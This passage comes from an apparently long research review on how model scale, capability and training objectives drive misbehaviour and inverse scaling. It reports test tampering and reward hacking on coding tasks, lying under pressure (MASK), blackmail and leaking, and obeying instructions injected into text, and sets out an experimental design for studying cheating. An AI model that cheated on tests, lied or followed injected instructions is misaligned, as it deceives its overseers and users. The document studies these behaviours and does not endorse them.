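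A further problem with AgentHarm is that its safety score is one minus the share of the harmful task that the agent completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails looks safe. This score can make capability appear to cause misbehavior even if every model is equally willing to do harm.

### Models that separate size from capability

Some researchers have built statistical models of how size, capability and test scores are related. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, started from the fact that families of models, such as Llama 2 in its several sizes, differ in how much capability they gain from the same computation. In slightly simplified form, they assumed that

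*S* ≈ θ_f log *C* + ν_f

logit(*E*) ≈ β · *S* + α

Here *C* is training computation, *S* is a short list of capabilities estimated from standard benchmarks, and *E* is the error rate on a harder task. The subscript *f* marks numbers that differ between model families. It appears only in the first equation, so two models with the same capabilities should do equally well on the harder task, even if they belong to different families.

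This worked well for skills. Among 77 base models, one component explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and three explained about 97%. Within each model family, the main component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation (R² above 0.9). The researchers also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models.

The assumption behind the second equation is doubtful for misbehavior, because two equally capable models may have had very different safety training. It clearly fails in the two-developer example. It also looks wrong in Wang and colleagues' data, where safety still differed a lot between developers after the researchers adjusted for capability. On a scale from 0 to 1, the developer's effect was 0.34 for blackmail and leaking, and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

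A second difficulty is that the capability estimate may partly measure size. Kearns analyzed models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks with a factor model, which explains the correlations among scores by a few unobserved factors. One factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. It tracked the logarithm of parameter count with an R² of 0.474, and Kearns concluded that it was largely a stand-in for size. Size explains just under half of this factor's variation, so the factor also reflects something else. But a researcher who uses such a factor to hold capability constant will also remove part of the effect of size.

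Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes each capability depend on parameter count, treats benchmark noise as a separate term, and assumes an S-shaped relationship between capability and test scores. Two factors then replace the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. However, a version with the S-shaped relationship but no parameter count gave nearly the same result (41% and 37%), so the change seems to come mostly from the shape of the curve. The structured model had a lower average squared error than Ruan and colleagues' method when predicting scores on unseen tasks (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

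Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, gave each family its own starting level of ability and assumed that parameters and training data have the same effect in every family:

ability = family term + β · (size, training data)

The family term absorbs whatever a family's models have in common, such as architecture and data sources. A study of misbehavior needs something close to this method, although Cai and colleagues applied it to ordinary benchmarks. But the method treats the family terms as random draws unrelated to size, so if the developers of the largest models also have the best training recipes, the estimate of β will include some of the benefit of those recipes.

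### Separating honesty from accuracy

A different approach is to design a test whose score doesn't depend on capability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. Tests such as TruthfulQA check whether a model's answers are true, so a model can score higher just by knowing more. MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without that pressure.

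Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable statement, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by casting it as a spokesperson with something to hide. The researchers also ask the model about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no statements they add two related questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is true. It is inaccurate if the belief is false.

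Across 27 models from five families, training computation had a correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Accuracy and honesty are clearly different properties, but the negative correlation does not show that scale causes lying. It pools models from several developers, and the honesty score also depends on how often a model has a consistent belief. A model without one cannot lie by MASK's definition, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 60% of the examples and a large one on 90%, and each lies half the time when it has one. Their honesty scores would be 70% and 55%, even though the large model is no more likely to lie when it has a belief. Other versions of the score gave slightly weaker negative correlations. In *The MASK Benchmark*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, the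 researchers therefore wrote that they were not confident that honesty falls with scale, only that it does not improve.

Honesty scores have risen a great deal since the original study, in which well-known models lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. The highest honesty score is now 96.3% on Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses 500 private examples. An earlier version of the same page, Scale AI's *MASK*, listed a top score of 96.1% in September 2025, so the test no longer distinguishes the best models well. The way the examples were made also biases the scores. Contributors wrote the pressure prompts while trying to make seven particular models lie, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama, which may put those models at a disadvantage.

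A single developer's more capable models do not consistently score higher. On the leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% and the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 87.9%, both with extended reasoning. The order of Sonnet and Opus was reversed in a later generation. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the three. More reasoning doesn't consistently raise scores either. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72.3% to 82.1%, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored 49.7% at low reasoning effort and 46.8% at high effort, a difference within the margin of error.

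Developers' own figures are even harder to compare, because some developers have changed the test. xAI used a modified version for Grok 4.20, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a section on a version called MASK-Rectified.

### What can statistical adjustment recover?

The simplest adjustment is to give each developer, or each family of models, its own intercept. Economists call these fixed effects. In the two-developer example, the regression would be

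sycophancy = developer's intercept + *b* × capability

With a separate intercept for each developer, the regression compares each model only with others from the same developer and recovers the slope within developers, *b* = 0.5 percentage points of sycophancy per point of capability. This removes the influence of anything that is the same for all of a developer's models, such as safety effort or contamination if they are constant. Intercepts for model families are usually better, because models in one family tend to be released together and share a pretraining recipe.

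A single value of *b* can hide differences between developers, though. If capability increases sycophancy under one developer's training objective and reduces it under another's, the average effect may be close to zero. Researchers can estimate a separate slope for each family, but most families have only a few models. Wang and colleagues had six developers with at least four models each. Within these developers, the correlations between capability and safety were positive in some cases and negative in others, averaging −0.14 for blackmail and leaking and +0.26 for jailbreaks. The signs may differ because the objective changes the effect of capability, or because the samples are too small to give reliable estimates.

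Leaving out one developer at a time shows whether a result depends on a single company. In the example, removing either developer turns the slope from negative to positive, because the negative slope came entirely from the gap between the two. But the correlation between R-Judge's balanced accuracy and MMLU stayed between +0.66 and +0.82 whichever developer Wang and colleagues left out. A stable result can still be confounded. If every developer gives its larger models more safety training, leaving one out will change very little.

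None of these adjustments works when a developer changes the recipe and the size together, which is common because companies build models for different purposes. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, reports that xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 was dishonest on 71.9% of MASK examples. xAI said that the result was not a serious concern because the model was meant for coding, and that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in capabilities that could be misused. Because the two models have different purposes, it is hard to treat them as weaker and stronger versions of the same product. Studies of how often released coding agents cheat have the same problem.

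Suppose developer A gave its small model one round of preference training, its medium model two and its large model three, and sycophancy rose by 5 percentage points at each step. The increase could come entirely from the added capability or entirely from the added round of training. Capability could also add 10 points at each step while the training removes 5. All three explanations fit the data perfectly, and fixed effects cannot distinguish them because the training recipe changes with size within the company. More models would not help if each larger one also received another round. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train the large model with one round of preference training, or the small model with three.

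## What must a controlled scaling experiment hold fixed?

In a factorial design, researchers train every combination of model size and training recipe, so the two no longer change together. The simplest version crosses two sizes with two rewards, one sound and one flawed. Studies of reward hacking have used such grids of reward and policy size. Researchers can also add datasets as a third factor.

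For each comparison to answer a different causal question, everything else should match across the grid: the prompts, the training budget, the test and the number of random seeds. A seed is a number that sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Large and small models, both with the flawed reward | What does scale do under a flawed objective? |
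| Large and small models, both with the sound reward | Does scale matter without the flaw? |
| Flawed and sound rewards, at one size | What does the objective do at that size? |
| The effect of the flaw in large models, minus its effect in small ones | Does scale change the effect of the objective? |
| Two datasets, with the same size and objective | What does the data do? |

A study that trains several sizes with only a flawed reward can answer only the first question.

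The format of a test can affect how strongly results depend on scale, even when every model takes the same test. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested several formats of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Scale explained 68% of the variance in loss when they scored the text of each answer, but only 28% when they scored its letter. A small model may do badly just because it can't handle the format, so researchers should try the test on their smallest model first.

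### Suites of models with one recipe

Pretraining many models is expensive, so researchers often share them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released an early shared suite, *Pythia*. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and eight more models on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model trained on the same text in the same order, and the researchers saved each model at 154 points. Small and large models saved at the same step had therefore trained on exactly the same text.

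They also used the suite to test the effect of data by repeating the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones. This reduced gender bias on a targeted benchmark.

But under a fixed recipe, the amount of training data per parameter can still vary with model size. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found in *PolyPythias* that the smaller models' accuracy dropped for part of training, a problem known as saturation. Differences between fully trained models may therefore partly reflect how long each trained relative to its size.

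Researchers can hold the ratio of tokens to parameters constant instead, but then larger models are trained on more text. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) did this with 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, training each size on 25 versions of the pretraining data, always with 100 tokens per parameter. Whatever researchers hold fixed, something else changes with model size, because parameters, tokens and computation can't all vary independently.

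| Held fixed | What changes as the model grows | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | More computation, fewer tokens per parameter | What do extra parameters do, given the same text? |
| Tokens per parameter | More text and more computation | What happens when parameters and text grow together? |
| Computation | Less text | What is the effect of spending a fixed budget on a larger model? |

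The amount of pretraining can determine whether a larger model performs better. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and through the later stages of training. With 80 billion tokens of general pretraining, the small model solved 12.1% of mathematics problems after SFT and the large one solved 11.3%. With 160 billion tokens, the figures were 12.8% and 22.0%. A researcher who used only the shorter runs would have concluded that size made no difference.

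Held and colleagues trained 255 models with varying amounts of computation, 85 on each of three text collections, and measured the probability each model gave to answers endorsing risky behavior. With more computation, models gave more probability to answers in favor of self-improvement, gaining influence and copying themselves. The probability rose much faster on two web-heavy collections than on openly licensed text. For answers in favor of resisting correction, it fell by 0.03 to 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in computation, depending on the collection. Since the objective was always next-token prediction, a change of objective can't explain these differences. But the effects were small, and a base model that gives more probability to a statement will not necessarily act on it.

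The largest of these recent suites is Delphi, from the open research project Marin. According to the model page for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a single recipe sets the configuration for each computing budget, up to a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. There are also suites in other languages, such as the five models described in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), all trained on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese. But most of these suites contain only base models, and none trains models of each size with both a sound reward and a flawed one.

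### Hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. A learning rate that works well for a small model may be bad for a large one. If researchers tune it at one size and use the same value at every other size, they may mistake the effects of poor tuning for effects of scale.

It is therefore better to fix the rule for choosing hyperparameters than their values. Magnusson and colleagues set the batch size and learning rate with formulas that depend on scale. Biderman and colleagues also lowered the learning rate as models grew, from 0.001 for the smallest to 0.00012 for the largest. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) instead searched for good settings separately at each size, choosing them by validation loss and keeping the final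 test data out of the search. A study of misbehavior should likewise never use its measurements of misbehavior to choose settings.

Individual models can also depart from the recipe. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) excludes the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from its size comparisons. That model has 16 layers, while the next smaller and next larger models both have 24. Its developers also trained it with a different number format after an earlier run became unstable.

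### Checkpoints from successive stages

Another design follows a single model through training and tests it after each stage. This holds size and pretraining fixed and shows when a behavior appeared. The Allen Institute's published checkpoints (saved copies of a model) suit this design well. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 42 of them from the three stages of Olmo 3's pretraining.

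Moving from one training stage to the next usually changes the objective, the data and the total amount of training together. If sycophancy rises between SFT and DPO, the cause could be the DPO objective, the preference pairs or the extra training. To separate these, researchers can start several runs from the same SFT checkpoint and change one factor in each. The effect of DPO may still depend on the SFT that came before it.

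Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which improves the model, so a checkpoint from the middle of a stage may do worse than a model whose whole schedule was planned for that amount of text. Qi and colleagues therefore completed the schedule for every model and studied only the final checkpoints. Finishing the schedule matters less for some purposes, such as predicting which dataset would work best, where Magnusson and colleagues found that unfinished models did as well as finished ones trained with the same amount of computation.

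Earlier reinforcement learning is harder to control for, because developers of released models rarely document it fully. A model that has already learned to exploit tests may start cheating sooner in a new experiment. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) therefore studied reward hacking in two models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became standard. Every condition it compared had 200 training steps and the same number of sampled responses. But a larger model may learn more from each step, so a study should also compare models at the same proxy reward.

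### Models matched on loss or capability

To learn whether size matters apart from capability, researchers can compare a small and a large model that are equally capable. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, provide some support for using prediction loss to measure capability. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them on 12 tasks during training. When they plotted scores against loss, all three sizes fell on the same curve.

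Researchers could likewise plot misbehavior against loss for models of each size. If every size fell on one curve, size would have no visible effect beyond its effect on loss. If the large models misbehaved more at the same loss, size would also matter in some other way. Comparing sizes at the same loss approximates the controlled direct effect of scale.

Matching models by loss controls for capability only as well as loss measures it. Losses are hard to compare between models that differ in text, tokenizer or architecture, all of which Du and colleagues held fixed. A small model also needs more training text than a large one to reach the same loss, so models matched on loss differ in how much text they were trained on. Loss also averages over many skills. In Du and colleagues' models, MMLU scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, so matching models at higher losses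 would reveal little about abilities that develop below that point.

Matching models on a relevant skill, such as finding exploits, is more direct, but noisy test scores can make the match inaccurate. If researchers select the best small models and the worst large ones to get equal scores, some of the small models were probably lucky and some of the large ones unlucky, so the large models are probably still more capable on average. A second test with new questions would reveal the difference.

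### Interaction depends on the measurement scale

Size and training interact if the effect of one depends on the other. Whether they interact can depend on the units used to measure misbehavior. Log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of misbehavior. Suppose a small model with sound training has log-odds of −3, and that greater size and flawed training each add 1.5.

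| | Sound training | Flawed training | Effect of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | −3.0 (4.7%) | −1.5 (18.2%) | +1.5 log-odds, or 13.5 percentage points |
| Large model | −1.5 (18.2%) | 0.0 (50.0%) | +1.5 log-odds, or 31.8 percentage points |

There is no interaction in log-odds, but in percentage points flawed training does more than twice as much harm in the large model. As a ratio, its effect is smaller in the large model, where it multiplies the rate by 2.7, compared with 3.8 in the small model. If the small model had started at log-odds of 0, then with the same two additions, flawed training would have raised the rate by 31.8 percentage points in the small model and 13.5 in the large one.

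The right scale for comparing misbehavior rates depends on the question. Percentage points are better for estimating how many users a model will harm, and log-odds are better for asking whether training pushed both models equally hard. Researchers should choose a scale before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that supports their theory.

Some interactions appear whatever units are used to measure misbehavior. If model scale has no effect under a sound reward but increases misbehavior under a flawed one, no change of units will make the two effects equal. The same is true if flawed training increases misbehavior in large models and reduces it in small ones. These patterns are much better evidence that capability and the objective act together than a larger gap in percentage points is.

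Very low or high rates can also hide a change. In Marin's smaller models, accuracy on some benchmarks stays near chance even while the probability of the right answer steadily improves. A study should therefore record answer probabilities as well as final choices.

### Why the number of trained models matters most

Asking a model more questions gives a better estimate of how that model behaves, but not of how a model of the same size trained with a different seed would behave. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds could be as high as 2 percentage points for billion-parameter models.

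Suppose misbehavior varies between seeds by the same amount and averages 20%. Testing one model on 1,000 questions gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2.4 points, which includes both the variation between seeds and the error from the limited number of questions. Using 10,000 questions reduces the standard error only to 2.0. Training a second model and testing both on 1,000 questions each reduces it to 1.7.

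With one model of each size, a gap would have to exceed about 5.5 points to be unlikely to arise from chance differences between seeds, even with unlimited questions. An interaction compares four models, so it would have to exceed about 8 points. With three seeds in each of the four cells, an interaction of about 4.5 points would be enough. These figures assume that researchers know how much results vary between seeds, which they cannot learn from one run per cell.

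Some runs also go badly wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues trained models of five sizes, using ten random seeds for each. Results were mostly consistent, but two of the ten models with 410 million parameters were outliers whose loss spiked during training. Anyone who had trained only one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier.

Checkpoints don't solve this problem, because those from one run share a seed. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight Pythia models at eight points in training and fitted regressions to the 64 results for each task. Their significance tests treated the 64 results as separate observations, although they had only eight independent runs from which to draw conclusions about size. They acknowledged that a model might have peculiarities that others of the same size would not share. *Coupled Scaling* (2026)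 is more explicit, counting its data on 62 tasks as evidence from four runs.

Whether a finding holds up can depend on what is treated as the sample. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) found that instruction tuning reduced flip rates by 7 points. The result was robust when they treated the questions as the sample, but not when they used their 23 pairs of models instead.

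A study of the shape of a trend needs at least four or five model sizes, with several seeds at each. Two sizes can show a difference, but not whether the trend is steady, levels off or reverses. Three sizes can reveal a bend, but with one run at each, a single unusual model could produce it. Magnusson and colleagues' basic scaling curve for loss has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through three points, leaving no data to check the fit.

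### A specification for one behavior

A study could use the following design to check whether models cheat on coding tasks by writing expected test answers into their programs or tampering with the tests.

- **Size and capability:** Train base models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with a short and a long pretraining run at each size and three seeds for each combination. This makes 24 base models. The two lengths should differ enough that some small models match larger ones in capability.
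- **Data:** Give each base model SFT on the same prompts, in one version with only honest solutions and in another with some that cheat.
- **Objective:** Follow each version with reinforcement learning under two rewards. The flawed reward checks only tests that the model can see and edit, while the sound one also runs protected hidden tests. This makes 96 final models.
- **Outcomes:** Measure the share of responses that cheat, as graded by people who don't know which model wrote them. Honest but wrong programs don't count. Also record the log-odds that the model gives to a cheating solution over an honest one.
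- **Capability tests:** Before reinforcement learning, measure how often each model solves problems that it can't cheat on, and how often it finds a flaw in a test when asked to look for one.

All runs should use the same prompts and the same number of sampled responses, and researchers should tune hyperparameters at each size using the hidden-test score under the sound reward. For questions about size, they should treat the 24 base models as the independent units. Each base model leads to four final models, so researchers can measure the effects of data and objective within the same base model.

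Before training, the researchers should commit to a main measurement scale, the smallest effect they would consider important (perhaps 10 percentage points) and these predictions:

- If capability alone causes cheating, cheating will rise with the ability to find flaws under both rewards, and changing the reward or the SFT data will make little difference.
- If the objective or the data alone causes it, changing that factor will shift cheating by a similar amount in log-odds at every level of capability, and capability will have little effect.
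- If capability matters only under a flawed objective, cheating will rise with capability under the flawed reward and stay nearly level under the sound one.
- If size matters apart from these skills, large and small models that match on both capability tests will still differ.

Changing the length of pretraining is an imperfect way to vary capability, because the additional text might also change how inclined a model is to cheat. If models of equal size and skill cheat at different rates after short and long pretraining, researchers can't attribute the whole effect of longer pretraining to capability.

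They should also use the three smaller sizes to predict the results for the 8-billion-parameter models before training them. Marin did this for prediction loss, and its forecast for its largest model was within 0.2% of the actual value. Cheating would probably be much harder to forecast, but a large error would at least show that the trend in the smaller models doesn't hold at the larger size.

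## Why do larger models do worse on some tasks?

The early evidence that larger models can do worse came from simpler comparisons of existing models. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested four families of models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

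Lin and colleagues proposed that such answers are imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are likely in the training text. A model trained to predict text would repeat them more often as its predictions improved. Alternatively, the test may have been unfair to large models, because when the researchers wrote 437 of the questions, they discarded any that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. However, the GPT-Neo/J models were not used in this filtering and showed the same trend. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference, but when the researchers changed one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better.

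The scoring rule may explain some of the trend, because "No comment" counts as truthful and small models gave fewer informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't evade the question. None of these checks changed the training data or the objective, so imitation is a plausible explanation but not a proven one. Larger models also don't always do worse. In the *Safetywashing* study, TruthfulQA scores rose with capability among the chat models, which had been through later stages of training.

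### Four proposed causes

The Inverse Scaling Prize, the public contest that produced the 11 tasks mentioned at the start, collected more examples. Entrants submitted 99 tasks with results for GPT-3, and the organizers tried them on other model families, some unreleased, to catch any that depended on the quirks of one family. All 11 winners received third prizes. No task qualified for a higher prize, often because it didn't show a serious enough real-world consequence. Entrants had searched for tasks on which larger models do worse, so the contest shows that inverse scaling happens but not how common it is.

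McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes, one of which is that a model may follow memorized text instead of its instructions. In the Memo Trap task, the model must write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", but larger models choose "fonder" more often than smaller ones do.

Another reason is that larger models imitate bad patterns in the training text. In the Modus Tollens task, models read that if John has a pet then he has a dog, and that he doesn't have a dog. They then have to say whether it follows that he doesn't have a pet. It does, but people often get such arguments wrong, and larger models did too.

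A task may also contain an easier distractor task. NeQA inserts "not" into ordinary questions, so models must complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models score near chance. Larger models have learned that a beagle is a dog but don't account for the "not", so they choose "dog" and score below chance.

Finally, the examples in a prompt may be correct but misleading. The Hindsight Neglect task shows the model ten bets in which every wise bet wins and every foolish one loses, then asks about a foolish bet that happened to win. Larger models are better at picking up the false pattern that winning bets are wise, so they call the bet a good decision.

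| Proposed cause | Likely source | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text (Memo Trap) | Capability and data: larger models memorize more, and the training text repeats the quotation | Train each size on text with and without the famous quotations |
| Imitation (Modus Tollens) | Data and objective: the text contains mistakes, and training rewards predicting them | Correct the mistakes in the text; separately, keep the text and penalize the mistakes |
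| Distractor task (NeQA) | Capability: enough for the easy task but not for the hard one | Ask every size the same questions with and without "not" |
| Misleading examples (Hindsight Neglect) | Capability and the prompt: only an able model notices the false pattern | Keep the models and use examples that break the pattern |

The contest ran none of these tests in full, and the evidence for some of the causes is weak. In Modus Tollens, for example, the correct answer is always "Yes", so a small model that tends to answer "Yes" regardless of the logic scores 100%. The fall to nearly 0% in larger models may reflect a change in which word they favor, rather than a growing tendency to copy human errors.

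The evidence about the objective is better for a related behavior, toxic text. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which pretraining with an objective based on human preferences led to much better scaling. But later training doesn't reliably fix inverse scaling. On a task that asks models to repeat a sentence without correcting its spelling mistake, inverse scaling was stronger in two series of models that developers had fine-tuned using human feedback.

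### When the trend reverses

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, accuracy fell and then rose as the models got larger, and on the last it rose throughout.

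Wei and colleagues suggested that distractor tasks could produce this U shape. A small model can do neither the distractor task nor the true one, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the distractor task, and a large one can ignore it and do the true task. Suppose a question has two options, and a model does the true task with probability *t*, does the distractor task with probability *d*, and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is then

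*t* + (1 − *t* − *d*)/2 = 1/2 + (*t* − *d*)/2

| Model | Does the distractor task (*d*) | Does the true task (*t*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.1 | 20% |
| Large | 0.1 | 0.8 | 85% |

Accuracy falls while *d* grows faster than *t*, even though the medium model is better at the true task than the small one. This can happen without any change to the training objective. Wei and colleagues called this explanation speculative and did not test it. They also noted that measuring performance on the distractor task alone would be an imperfect test, because the two tasks might affect each other.

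The reversal is evidence against a fixed conflict between next-token prediction and these tasks. If better prediction always favored the wrong answer, accuracy would keep falling as prediction improved. PaLM's largest model was trained on the same kind of objective as the smaller ones and predicted text better, yet it did better than the medium-sized models on six of the tasks. This makes sense because in ordinary text, a request for an unusual ending changes which words are likely to follow, and a model that predicts text well enough should learn this.

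But the reversal doesn't show that the objective is harmless. Models trained on prediction may learn the distractor task at a much smaller scale than the true one, and models between those scales will then consistently give wrong answers. The recovery was also incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including Memo Trap and NeQA, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens but scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

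Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the Prompt Injection task, a model must copy or capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Models improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training computation, as better instruction-following helped them learn to copy. Beyond that point they got worse, because better instruction-following also led them to obey the instructions inside the sentences.

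Some of the failures also depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the four remaining inverse trends all became U-shaped or flat. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, PaLM models of every size got almost every Modus Tollens question right. The networks were the same, so they must already have had much of the ability they failed to show with the original prompts.

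### More parameters or more text?

The PaLM curves do not isolate the effect of parameters. The smallest model, with 1 billion, had trained on only 40 billion tokens, while the computation used for the largest implies about 780 billion. Michaelov and Bergen separated the two by testing the eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. They used ten multiple-choice tasks from the contest and two versions of TruthfulQA. For each task they fitted a regression of this form, after standardizing all the variables:

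accuracy = *b*₁ log(parameters) + *b*₂ log(tokens) + *b*₃ log(parameters) × log(tokens)

A negative *b*₁ means that larger models did worse, and a negative *b*₂ means that models did worse as they trained on more text. A negative *b*₃ means that extra text was worse for larger models. The table gives each estimate divided by its standard error.

| Task | Parameters | Tokens | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
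| TruthfulQA, one true answer | −10.9 | −11.5 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA, several true answers | −24.7 | −23.9 | −12.0 |
| Memo Trap | −10.1 | −11.3 | −9.7 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.2 | −9.6 | −6.4 |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.2 | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Resisting Correction | +5.1 | +5.6 | −1.9 |

The first five tasks show clear inverse scaling with both parameters and training text. Performance on the sixth, which asks models to repeat a spelling mistake, improved overall with parameters and text, but the 12-billion-parameter model got worse late in training. Most of the other six tasks showed no clear pattern. The values overstate how certain these results are, because checkpoints from one training run are not independent.

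Accuracy fell as models of fixed size were trained further, so inverse scaling doesn't require a larger network. More training on the same text with the same objective can cause it. This fits the idea that prediction rewards the wrong answer, but it also fits the distractor explanation, since a model gains skills as it trains. Every run used next-token prediction, so the study doesn't show whether another objective would have prevented the decline. It also doesn't show whether the decline would eventually reverse, since the largest Pythia run used about a hundredth of the computation of the largest PaLM run.

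Michaelov and Bergen's results also cast doubt on the four categories, because a task's category did not clearly predict whether accuracy would fall during training. Accuracy fell sharply on Pattern Match Suppression, which asks a model to break a repeating pattern, but not on NeQA, although the contest had classed both as distractor tasks. Accuracy on NeQA did fall in larger models from Anthropic, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, so the threshold for this decline may differ from task to task.

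### Do long answers explain the gap?

More recent work looks for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems. On 115 of these, models with at most 10 billion parameters scored an average of 28 percentage points higher than those with about 70 billion or more. The large models also wrote longer answers to these 115 problems, averaging 202 tokens against 127 for the small models.

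To test whether length was the cause, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models and told them to be brief, for example by setting a 50-word limit for mathematics.

| | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief answers | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

Large models went from 13 points behind to 8 points ahead on the mathematics problems, and from 27 points behind to 16 points ahead on the science problems. Brevity did not help on a reading comprehension benchmark, where the gap grew slightly.

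This is good evidence that large models can solve many of the problems they got wrong, but for several reasons it is weaker evidence that verbosity mediates two-thirds of the effect of scale.

Hakim held the instruction to be brief constant, but not the length of the answers. That instruction can also change how a model reasons or formats its answer, and a short answer is easier for an automatic scorer to read. The instruction also cut large models' median answer to 78 tokens, well below the usual average for small models. Measuring an indirect effect through length would require large models to write answers as long as the small models' normal ones. The 14.8-point gap is closer to a controlled direct effect, the difference that remains when every model has to be brief.

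Some of the large models' 26-point gain may also be regression to the mean, because Hakim selected problems on which they had done badly. Each model gave a single, fixed answer per problem, so almost any change of prompt would give the large models another chance to answer correctly. Researchers could measure this effect by rewording the prompt without limiting the length of answers, or by asking for brief answers to the other 1,370 problems, where the large models might lose accuracy.

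Hakim also chose the large models partly because they tended to overthink, and acknowledges that the 67% reduction is therefore an upper bound. Two of these four models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, are below the study's own cutoff for a large model.

Even if larger models do worse because they are more verbose, the verbosity could come from either capability or training. Hakim suspects preference training, because human judges tend to favor thorough answers and larger models may learn this preference more fully. Consistent with this, verbosity differed more between sizes among instruction-tuned models than among base models. If Hakim is right, capability and a flawed reward are acting together. Testing this would require training models of several sizes with and without a reward that favors length.

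### Models that read images

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for inverse scaling in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested 19 models from four families on eight standard benchmarks, comparing only models from the same family. For each type of question, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted the number that only the larger model got right. They recorded a difference of at least 5 as a case of inverse scaling.

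Saxena and colleagues found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Some gaps were large. On a jigsaw task, a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, while one with 30 billion scored 60%. However, the 30-billion model uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, so it is debatable which model is larger. Excluding models of this kind left 193 cases. In the three families with more than two models, the smallest model beat the largest by at least 5 questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons, so most of the failures in those families are local dips in a curve that rises overall. In the fourth family, Molmo 2, which has only two models, the smaller one led by that margin in 20 of 222 comparisons.

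The researchers also asked both models in each case to reason step by step. The smaller model's typical lead fell from 8 questions to 0, and in 101 cases the larger model came out ahead. But 96 cases still met the original threshold, and some of the change came from smaller models doing worse. A lack of explicit reasoning therefore doesn't fully explain why the larger models did worse.

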